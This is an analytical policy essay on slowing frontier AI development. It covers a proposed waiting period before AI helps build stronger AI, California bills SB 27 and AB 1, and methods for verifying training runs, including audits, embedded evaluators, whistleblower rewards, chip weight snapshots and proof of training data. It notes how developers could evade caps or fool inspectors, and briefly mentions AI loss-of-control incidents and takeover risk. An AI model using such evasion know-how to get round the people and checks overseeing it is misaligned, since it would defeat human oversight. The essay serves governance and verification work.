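A week before Becker introduced his bill, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave an early outline of a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules on the pace of the frontier as a whole. The government could block training it considered too risky, which comes close to a licence. Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei compared this wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

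A fixed 60-day wait adds relatively little to the development time of a model that takes a year to build, but it more than doubles the time for one that would take six weeks. This assumes that developers can't do useful research while they wait. In practice they can, which weakens the effect considerably.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. In *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) relays Reuters’ observation that 14 days is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose.

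A company that waits alone gives its competitors an advantage, so it is reasonable for Anthropic to propose a stricter rule in law than the one it follows voluntarily. But under the voluntary version, Anthropic itself judges which models advance the frontier, and nobody can fine it for judging wrongly. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar objection to Amodei's September essay, which compared outside monitors at Anthropic to bank supervisors. He argued that bank supervisors are effective because they have serious government penalties behind them. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei's November proposals for legislation meet the objection about penalties, at least in principle.

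### How much time such rules would buy

Gould and Bostock tested Amodei's proposal using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the best AI they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

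Simple arithmetic shows why this matters so much. If a generation takes longer to build than the waiting period, the time lost in that generation is:

delay = W × (1 − s_old / s_new)

W is the length of the wait, s_old is the speed of research with the best model the company may still use, and s_new is the speed with the new one. If the new model would make research twice as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by 30 days. If it would make research only 25% faster, the delay is 12 days. Over four generations, delays of 30 days each would add up to 120 days, close to Gould and Bostock's result, though their model is far more detailed.

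Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's model, each day of a 60-day wait adds about two days of delay. If longer waits had a proportional effect, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months, about twice the longest wait Amodei proposes.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day version in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if Anthropic's researchers did nothing during the six waits, the delay would total only 84 days.

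The pre-training delay probably does even less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic can use the time for other research, and its competitors need not wait at all. The delay could still be worthwhile if it gives Anthropic better security by January.

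A cap on research computing would have a larger immediate effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. They expect this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting. Lifland and colleagues suggest that SB 27 as a whole would cause a delay of "quite optimistically, a year or so". They like combining the cap with the waiting period because the cap slows research at once, while the waiting period matters most after AI has taken over the research.

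These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent. They also depend on how much AI will speed up research, which nobody has yet observed at full automation. The estimates are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates. Anthropic's six-week delay would appear more important than an industry-wide cap only under a very different model.

In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a Swift Centre panel of professional forecasters gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary restraint, would delay TED-AI by at least a year. TED-AI means AI that surpasses top human experts at almost all intellectual work. The forecasters had to judge both whether governments and companies will act and whether the measures would work, so a strict law, if enacted, could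 have a better chance of causing such a delay than this figure suggests.

### Ways around SB 27

According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill's most serious flaw is that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its AI research with smaller ones. Suppose the best large model it may use is six months old and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If better methods have since cut the computation needed for the same ability by three quarters, a new model could match it with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and researchers could use that model the day it was finished. If this exempt model let them work at 90% of the speed they would have with the newest large one, a 60-day wait would set their research back by only six days.

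The 10^25 FLOP threshold also affects which companies the bill covers. Only research on models above it counts towards the billion-dollar spending test, so a company that shifted enough work to smaller models might escape the cap. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. Removing it would be simple for companies that already meet the spending test, since they can afford to keep records on small models too.

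The cap also depends on how a company measures computing power. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose its method. A company might own 100,000 chips rated at 2 × 10^15 operations a second and 100,000 rated at half that, and give one group to research and the other to customers. It would report a research share of 33% if research got the slower chips and 67% if research got the faster ones. Some of that difference is real, but chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data, so the slower ones may do research almost as well. A company with only one type of chip can't shift its share this way, which makes the rule unfair as well as easy to manipulate. The state could fix this by publishing a single conversion table for all chips.

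Research at outside companies could also get around the limits. A start-up could use a frontier developer's new model for AI research as soon as it went on sale, and none of that work would count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would then reach the developer. A rule against buying such results would help with formal contracts, but the results could also spread when people change jobs or publish papers.

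Finally, independent verification begins 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit the reports until then. Lifland and colleagues think the most important events could be over by then. Their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will match superhuman researchers by May 2027, and the others' median dates fall later that year. Even without these forecasts, the gap seems too long, because an unverified cap puts honest companies at a disadvantage and the attorney general would struggle to identify false reports. Verification could start at the same time as the cap, even if the first checks were crude.

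### Capture, definitions and China

Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills put real restrictions only on frontier laboratories, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off. He is right about SB 27, because a company that spends less than a billion dollars a year on frontier research would face neither limit and could buy access to a new model before the developer's own researchers were free to use it. Sacks' complaint about costs for small developers is stronger against audits that apply to every developer above 10^25 FLOP.

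Among the large laboratories, a percentage cap favours those with many customers. Google could expand its research by adding chips to serve its other users, while a rich laboratory with no products would have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle. Mowshowitz reports that roon, a pseudonymous commentator associated with OpenAI, supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about caps based on a fraction of computing power. The state could instead limit the absolute amount, but that would favour whichever company gets the most from each chip, and officials would have to adjust the limit as methods changed.

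Research that makes models more capable is also hard to define, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition. They would count any work that improves abilities, even if it also improves safety. Companies would have to describe around 30 randomly chosen projects from those they did not count, so that outsiders could judge the classification. This makes it harder to disguise ordinary research as safety work, but it also penalises some useful safety work. For instance, training models on human feedback made them both better behaved and much more useful, so it would have counted against the cap.

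Lifland and colleagues call the waiting period's definition good but somewhat vague. The bill would forbid only a "material" improvement, but if an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug in the training software, the repair might save an hour or make the next run possible. A law could avoid some disputes over what counts as material by barring the research staff's accounts from a new model and allowing recorded exceptions for safety work. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) instead proposes discussing legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. Such limits would not require classifying research projects, but officials would need reliable tests for those capabilities.

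Competition is the main reason to make any of these limits compulsory. White reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in support of SB 27, said companies "are not willing to risk falling behind" when discussing basic safety practices. If a law bound all five laboratories, they could no longer cite competition with one another as a reason to skip these practices, but the law could not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he also proposes export controls and talks with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed.

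The two sides disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs, and current evidence can't settle that. The objection that China would catch up is easier to answer for a delay of a few months than for one of several years, since export controls may offset some of the delay and Chinese developers also learn from American models. Under SB 27, the state could loosen the limits at a quarterly review if a Chinese laboratory came close. But California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and it has no intelligence service to track Chinese laboratories' progress. The federal government does, which is a good argument for having it set the limits instead.

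## How could inspectors check what a known developer declares?

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a run on its 100,000-chip cluster will use 10^26 FLOP, train on a listed set of data and be monitored continuously. The developer will keep records of all this anyway, because its engineers need them to find faults and its accountants need them to pay bills. An inspector can check the declaration by comparing records that different people made for different purposes.

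### Records behind a declaration

| Part of the declaration | Records that could confirm or contradict it | People to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Cluster schedule, showing which jobs used which chips and when; cloud bills; experiment logs | Cluster engineers; the cloud provider |
| The listed data | File inventory; data licences; contractors' invoices; the code that loads the data | Data engineers; contractors who write training tasks |
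| Monitoring and the power to stop | Alert logs; duty rosters; settings in the training code | Staff on call; the safety team |
| Expected ability and risk | Board papers; budget requests; results from trial models | Executives; the researchers who made the forecast |

For example, the experiment log might show a model that uses 300 billion weights per token and has processed 55 trillion tokens. That takes 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the declaration. But the cluster schedule shows all 100,000 chips busy for 45 days. At 40% of their peak, the chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, and the declared training would have taken only 29 days. The inspector would ask for a list of every job in the other 16 days.

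A cloud bill is better evidence than the developer's own log because it comes from another company, which has a financial reason to charge for all the computing used. At two dollars per chip-hour, the bill for 100,000 chips would be $216 million for 45 days, compared with $139 million for 29 days. Laboratories that own their data centres have no cloud bill, so inspectors would depend more on internal records and evidence from the chips.

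Data is harder to check, since nobody can read 55 trillion tokens. A random sample of 3,000 documents has a 95% chance of including at least one example of material that makes up a thousandth of the collection. For material that makes up a millionth, the sample would need about three million documents, so inspectors would have to use software to read them. Sampling also can't reveal files missing from the inventory. Scher mentions proposed methods for proving which data a model was trained on, but says they need more research before inspectors can use them.

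Safeguards are easier to test. At OpenAI, for instance, an inspector could check whether staff met the company's 30-minute limit for the 20 most recent alerts of the highest severity, or trigger a harmless test alert.

Board papers show what executives believed before anything went wrong, and staff can tell an inspector which other records to request. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly gives its inspectors the right to interview people at a facility. Scher also suggests having third parties test finished models for unexplained gains in ability. Such a gain would not prove that the developer lied, because forecasts of ability are too poor, but it would be a good reason to look at the records again.

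### How deep the inspectors go

The costs below are rough estimates for one large developer, assuming that a specialist costs $500,000 a year.

| Method | Access it needs | Yearly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Documents, selected logs and interviews | $1 million for ten people over ten weeks | Sees most events only afterwards |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and models, close to an employee's access | $3 million for six people | May come to depend on the company |
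| Resident inspectors | The site, daily records and meetings | $1 million for two people | Can miss technical problems |
| Signed statements | None beyond what the signatories know | A few days of staff time | Weak against a determined liar |
| Whistleblower programme | A secure channel to the authority | A small office, plus rewards paid from fines | Needs someone who knows and will talk |
| AI-assisted code review | All code, with findings limited to breaches | Mostly the initial work of building it | Inspectors must trust the reviewing software |

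All six together would cost a small fraction of the $140 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, so access and independence are harder problems than expense.

### Outside audits

The White House Accord, Illinois' SB 315 and a framework that OpenAI proposed to Congress in June 2026 all rely on outsiders to examine a company's controls. Under OpenAI's proposal, large developers would hire an auditor once a year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to remove from the report before publication. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete or the deletions were justified.

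Khan would specify in advance what the report must contain, appoint someone to settle disputes over redactions and give a regulator a complete confidential copy. California's vetoed SB 1047 included some of these measures. According to Legiplex, it would have required a yearly outside audit and let the attorney general read the unredacted report.

A 29-day run could also start and finish between annual audits. These audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures, such as who may stop a run, than to checking a particular run.

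The usual objection to audits is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that concealed huge debts. Good experimental evidence shows that the method of payment matters. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to randomly selected factories, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

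An AI regulator could copy all three changes. Repeating a measurement works well for checking a FLOP count or the response time to an alert, but less well for checking a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, because two honest evaluators may disagree.

Would-be auditors have interests of their own. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some injury claims if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their models. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies. In August 2026, the legislature passed a later version that sets up a framework for independent assessments, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026).

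### Evaluators and inspectors on site

An embedded evaluator tests models and safeguards from inside the company for months at a time, while a resident inspector mainly watches daily operations for breaches of the rules. The best-known precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Scher notes has kept full-time resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. These inspectors work for the government, so a plant's owner can't replace one who asks awkward questions.

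An inspector on site at OpenAI in May 2026 could have asked about the agents' notes at once, while an annual auditor would probably have read about them months later. But inspectors on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner liner. Resident inspectors were at the plant while the damage grew. The operator later accepted that its employees had misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and paid $28 million.

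AI inspectors would have an even harder job, because little of what they need to see is physical. Walking through a data centre would tell them almost nothing about what the chips are training. Resident inspectors would therefore need accounts on the company's systems and enough skill to interpret what they found, which would make them much more like embedded evaluators than nuclear inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to a plant's staff. Two years at one AI company seems long enough, since a single evaluator might see several generations of models in a year.

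### What METR learned at Anthropic

With internal data, outsiders can estimate how fast a developer's models are improving and how much of that comes from AI helping with the research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

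Outsiders can measure the pace of progress by testing released models, as Epoch AI does. The cause is much harder for them to identify, because buying more chips or hiring better researchers could also speed up a company's progress. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that can contradict a company's published account is useful even when nobody has broken a law.

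However, the published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, because a description of how AI makes research faster is close to a set of instructions. But without the evidence, readers can't recalculate the estimate, and a specialist who suspects that METR overestimated AI's contribution can't show where the mistake is. They have to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic, since Anthropic has more to gain from a favourable answer.

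A regulator could make up for much of what was lost in the deletions by having a second evaluator examine the full evidence under the same duty of confidentiality. The second evaluator would publish only whether it agreed and, if not, by how much its estimate differed. No law in force required Anthropic to give METR access, so no official could order such a review.

### California's AB 1

AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would give evaluators a legal right to work inside AI developers. According to her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. That threshold is a tenth of SB 27's, and a single training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost enough to exceed it. Mowshowitz,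 who strongly supports the bill, adds that it would lower SB 53's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

Bauer-Kahan wants to change SB 53 because the state depends heavily on what companies choose to share. She writes that it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face break-in, met the law's reporting threshold.

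| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Report within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk; covers loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 |
| Risk assessment | Follow the company's own framework | Assess catastrophic risk before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | None required | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
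| Stopping a developer | The attorney general can seek penalties | The Office of Emergency Services can also order a developer to suspend training, use or release |

AB 1's first deadline for a risk assessment comes when a company wants to use a model internally, after most of the training. In November, Governor Newsom's administration had recommended independent testing and verification through every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Embedded evaluators could assess a model before AB 1's deadline if they have access during training. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that evaluation would cover "every step—from development to deployment", which suggests that she intends them to have that access.

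Having the state assign the evaluators removes the most obvious conflict of interest. In her summary, Bauer-Kahan does not mention who would pay the evaluators, which systems they could enter or who would receive their findings, and the scheme could be strong or nearly useless depending on these details. The Gujarat experiment supports paying them from a common fund that all large developers contribute to. To check a declared run, the evaluators would need to read the cluster schedule, experiment logs, training code and alerts without asking permission each time. They would rarely need to copy any of this material, and they would never need to copy the weights.

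Inspectors should send their findings to the Office of Emergency Services and the company at the same time. Under the White House Accord, a government might hear of a serious problem only if the company's board decided to disclose it. The company should be able to correct factual errors, but a disagreement should not delay the report.

If an evaluator found that a run had exceeded its declared size or that monitoring was off, the office could use an emergency order to demand information or suspend the training. But emergency orders are for critical safety incidents, so for ordinary breaches like a wrong token count, the state would need a routine process, such as a written notice, a few days to correct the filing and then a fine.

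### How AB 1 compares with Carnegie's advice

The Carnegie Endowment published the study of SB 53, co-written by Ziosi, four weeks before Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill. Carnegie's advice is mostly about making the existing law work. The law's principle of "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned.

Carnegie says the most important choices include which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The frameworks' level of detail affects every kind of inspection, because an auditor can't check whether a company has kept a promise of "appropriate monitoring".

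Carnegie and Bauer-Kahan agree that the state needs more information about serious incidents and more capable evaluators. But AB 1 would add requirements that companies do not write themselves, and the power to enforce them. The advantage of Carnegie's gradual approach is that it produces evidence before the state commits to a particular rule. After the summer of 2026, that is a weaker argument for waiting on basic duties such as monitoring and incident reports, where the evidence already exists, but it is still a good argument against writing detailed tests of dangerous abilities into a statute. AB 1 would also make Carnegie's advice on sorting reports more urgent, because its shorter deadlines and wider definition of an incident would send the state many more reports.

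### Signed statements and whistleblowers

Scher suggests that companies periodically submit statements signed by at least five employees from different divisions, confirming that no forbidden research is under way. For a declared run, the head of the cluster could sign for the computation, a data engineer for the dataset and a safety researcher for the monitoring. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts, and those who wilfully make a false certification can face up to 20 years in prison.

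Requiring more people to sign a statement makes a lie harder to organise. If each of five people had a 30% chance of refusing to sign a false statement, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one refused would be 83%. But they share an employer and may hold valuable stock in it, so their decisions would not be independent and the true figure would be lower. Scher expects such statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They are still worth having because they require very few resources and make particular people responsible for finding out whether a claim is true.

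An employee who refuses to sign needs a safe way to report the problem. SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers, but MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* describes this protection as covering employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A cluster engineer who notices an undeclared job may fall outside that group. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, so the gap matters most when the conduct is dangerous but legal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that amendments had also removed contractors from SB 53's protections, although contractors may see much of a company's training data. AB 1 would strengthen the protections. The most useful change would be to cover contractors and everyone with access to training systems.

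Protection from dismissal may not persuade someone to risk a career in a field with so few employers. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects with the help of their information and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme would achieve little under SB 53, because the maximum penalty of $1 million would yield a reward of at most $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a year. A $300 million fine would yield a reward of $30 million to $90 million.

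Rewards can also attract weak or malicious tips, so officials need records to check them against. According to CalMatters, SB 53 protects employees who make reports by exempting those reports, as well as incident reports, from the state's public records law.

### Code review that reports only breaches

An inspector who could read all of a developer's code would learn the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher proposes that an AI system instead read the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. For a declared training run, it might report that the developer plans to use more tokens than it declared or that someone has disabled a monitor, without revealing the training method.

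Software companies already use AI tools to look for bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks some of these tools could be adapted for inspections. They would need to raise few false alarms because there is so much code to check. If a developer makes 20,000 changes a week and the tool wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors have 200 false alarms to investigate. At 0.1% they have 20, which a small team could manage.

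Inspectors also have to know that the review covers all the code and that the reviewing model is competent and honest. If the developer supplies the model, the developer is checking itself. A rival's model would be more independent, but few companies would let one read their code. A reasonable compromise would be for the regulator to choose a model with published weights and run it on the developer's premises. Scher also describes a cryptographically signed record of the developer's code, which would let inspectors confirm later that the code they are examining is the code the developer had when the record was signed.

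This technology is not ready to be the main check on a developer. The embedded evaluators could start by using it to decide what to read first, and could measure how many real problems it misses.

### Finding staff and keeping secrets

California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) observed that several attempts to require independent AI audits in the state had failed to become law. The profession is correspondingly small. Khan writes that no system of certified assessors exists and that building one would take years, which may explain why SB 27 would not require independent verification until October 2028. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that dozens of countries also want mandatory AI audits, so they will compete for the same auditors.

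Khan suggests it would be simpler for the government to do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. It might also work faster and more independently than a new private industry. Placing six evaluators at each of five companies would take 30 people and cost about $15 million a year. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have relevant research skills, so the government could probably find 30. AB 1's lower spending threshold might cover 20 companies, and the 120 evaluators they would need would be much harder to recruit. The government could begin with the largest developers and send a visiting team to the others.

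Private assessors will probably still have a role, if only because they can hire more quickly. In 2025 Bauer-Kahan proposed in another bill, AB 1405, that AI auditors enrol with the state and meet minimum standards (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Enrolment would let California exclude an assessor that had broken confidentiality or approved false figures.

The Carnegie study illustrates how small this field is. Since finishing work on it, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but evaluators would need limits on joining companies they had assessed, much like those for licensing officials. The state could also forbid them to hold shares in any AI developer, and would have to pay them enough to accept these restrictions.

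Each evaluator could also leak secrets, or a spy could steal their account. Companies can reduce these risks by providing access only on supervised machines in their own offices and recording what each evaluator opens. The regulator should hold those records, because a company could otherwise study them to see what the evaluators suspected.

### Penalties that match the gain

Inspections change a company's behaviour only if getting caught is expensive. As a rough rule, a fine deters a deliberate breach when

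F > G / p

where F is the fine, G is what the company gains from the breach and p is the chance that inspectors discover it. If an undeclared extension of a run is worth $50 million to a company and the chance of discovery is 25%, the fine has to exceed $200 million. Better inspections that raised the chance to 50% would halve that figure.

SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low by this measure, since it equals about five hours' rent for the 100,000-chip cluster. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the legislature had cut the maximum from $10 million, which would also have been too low. SB 1047's maximum penalty, 10% of the cost of computation, would have been $14 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover exceeds $200 million only for companies with turnover above about $6.7 billion.

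Refusing access to an evaluator or destroying a record should carry the same maximum penalty as the breach it might conceal. Otherwise, a company with something serious to hide could risk a smaller penalty by obstructing the inspection.

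## How could computing hardware show what was trained?

A developer that falsified enough of its schedules, logs and bills could mislead even a careful inspector. Evidence from its chips is harder to fake, because every calculation uses electricity and every training step changes the weights in a chip's memory. This evidence can show how much computation the chips did and when, and often whether they were training a model. It can't show why the developer trained the model or how dangerous the result is.

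Few of the methods for collecting such evidence are ready to use.

| Method | What it could show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used, and when | In daily use |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order | Feasible now within one cloud company, but not across several |
| Cryptographic commitment to a plan | Whether the developer has changed its plan since filing it | Feasible with ordinary software |
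| Power and activity readings | Whether a chip is training, or doing something undeclared | Prototypes, tested on one to eight chips at a time |
| Proof of training data | Whether the declared data produced the model | Prototype, tested on small models |
| Weight snapshots | Which training run a chip worked on | On paper |
| Hashed record of network traffic | Whether the data entering and leaving fits the declared work | On paper |
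| Limits built into AI chips | Whether a run stayed within its permitted size | On paper |

### Snapshots of the weights

The best-known design, from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), is meant to let governments check large training runs even when another state's hackers are trying to cheat.

Suppose a developer declares one run on its 100,000-chip cluster but secretly uses some of the chips for another run. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of it, often with billions of weights. At random moments, on average once every ten days, each chip's firmware (its built-in software) would briefly pause the chip and copy that piece to the developer's storage. The timing would be random because a developer who knew it could put false weights in the memory just beforehand.

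The firmware would also calculate a hash of the copy and keep it on the chip. A hash is a short string of characters that a public formula produces from a file. Even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. An inspector can therefore hold the hash without learning the weights, and later use it to check that the developer has handed over the same weights the chip recorded.

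The developer keeps a training transcript containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals, called checkpoints. To test a transcript, an inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close to the later one. It won't match exactly, because small hardware differences add up. Repeating a few segments takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

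The inspector then selects chips at random and either examines them on site or has the developer ship them to a neutral site. For each chip, the inspector confirms the serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. The developer can explain a hash from the declared run by producing the matching transcript, but to explain one from the secret run, it would have to reveal that run or invent a transcript good enough to pass the test.

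### How many chips to check

The chance of finding at least one chip that took part in a secret run is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

where q is the share of chips that took part and n is the number of random checks. If 1% of the chips took part, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The size of the cluster hardly matters, so the same 300 checks would do for a million chips if 1% of them took part.Larger violations take fewer checks to catch. At the speeds in the earlier examples, 1% of the cluster would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A developer that used 10% of it could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, but then 29 checks would be enough for a 95% chance of discovery.

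The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of the chips, choose from it at random, and reach the chosen chips before the developer can swap them. It also assumes that every chip used in the run holds an incriminating hash or shows signs of tampering. If chips record a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trained for 30 days has a 95% chance of having recorded at least one. This slightly lowers the chance that 300 checks detect the run, to 94%. For a 12-day run, the chance of detection falls to 88%.

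The weakest assumption is that inspectors can recognise a false transcript. Shavit left this problem open but hoped that inspectors could partly compensate by keeping some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

If the rule limits the size of a run, a snapshot taken before the run reached the limit can't show that the run broke it. Shavit therefore calculated how many checks it would take to catch a run that went on to twice the limit. With ten million chips in the world and a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would need around 6,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of catching one. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, on chips three times as fast as an H100, they would need 232,000. If each inspector handled 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate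 of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the numbers of checks and inspectors needed would now roughly double.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for false transcripts. They found that just after a language model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage a little better than similar text it has never seen, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it as

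memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the passage

If a model has an average loss of 3.2 on unseen text and 3.1 on a passage, its memorisation of the passage is 0.1. In a genuine transcript, memorisation jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage, but there is usually no such jump if the developer has invented the checkpoints.

A developer might also start from a finished model and look for innocent data that could have produced it. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the model's starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character changes both, so a false dataset does not fit the checkpoints.

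The main experiments trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens. Others examined published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. Testing 1% of the data was enough to detect interpolated checkpoints, and to detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used. These tests added about 1.3% to the computation used in training. For a $140 million run of 10^26 FLOP, that would be $1.8 million, plus the cost of repeating any suspicious segments.

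These experiments were much smaller than frontier training runs. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a fifteen-millionth of 10^26. The memorisation effect became clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training.

Data that a developer used but didn't report is harder to detect than data it reported but didn't use, because an inspector can't test for passages nobody has mentioned. Repeating a segment of the training usually reveals unreported data, but a developer that added a modest amount to only a few segments could avoid detection. The method is therefore better at confirming the bulk of a dataset than at ruling out a small collection of dangerous biology papers, which may be what a safety regulator most wants to check.

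Choi and colleagues' method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. It protects against false datasets only if the developer finalizes the data in advance, and in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data as it trains. This gap matters far more now than in 2023 because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

### Committing to a plan

A developer can use a hash to prove it hasn't rewritten its training plan. Before training, it sends the regulator a hash of the dataset, the settings and the conditions for stopping. If there is a dispute later, the developer produces the full plan and the regulator recalculates the hash, which won't match the original if the plan has changed. Shavit suggests having the chips log this hash too, which would prove that the plan came before the first snapshot.

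Filing a hash of the training plan costs almost nothing and needs no new hardware, but it only shows that the plan is unchanged. The developer may have filed a false plan or ignored a true one. A hash adds little when a regulator can read the full filing. It is more useful between governments, or for a dataset that a company will show inspectors only if there is a problem.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their proposed device would sit on every cable to the outside world, hash the traffic and send the hashes to the inspector. The inspector would later pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to supply the original data in a secure facility, where computers would repeat the declared work and compare the results. Checking 3,200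 records would give a 96% chance of catching a developer that had misreported one record in every thousand.

With such a device in place, a developer could still train a secret model inside the building, but would struggle to send the model or its output out unrecorded. Because rival governments won't trust each other's equipment, Cankaya and colleagues propose simple optical splitters that would let the developer see everything the inspector receives. Neither side would then have to rely on a processor that the other controls. They have published only the design so far, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

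### Telling training from other work

Adjusting the weights takes extra steps that a chip doesn't need when it answers a user, and these steps affect the chip's power draw and memory use.

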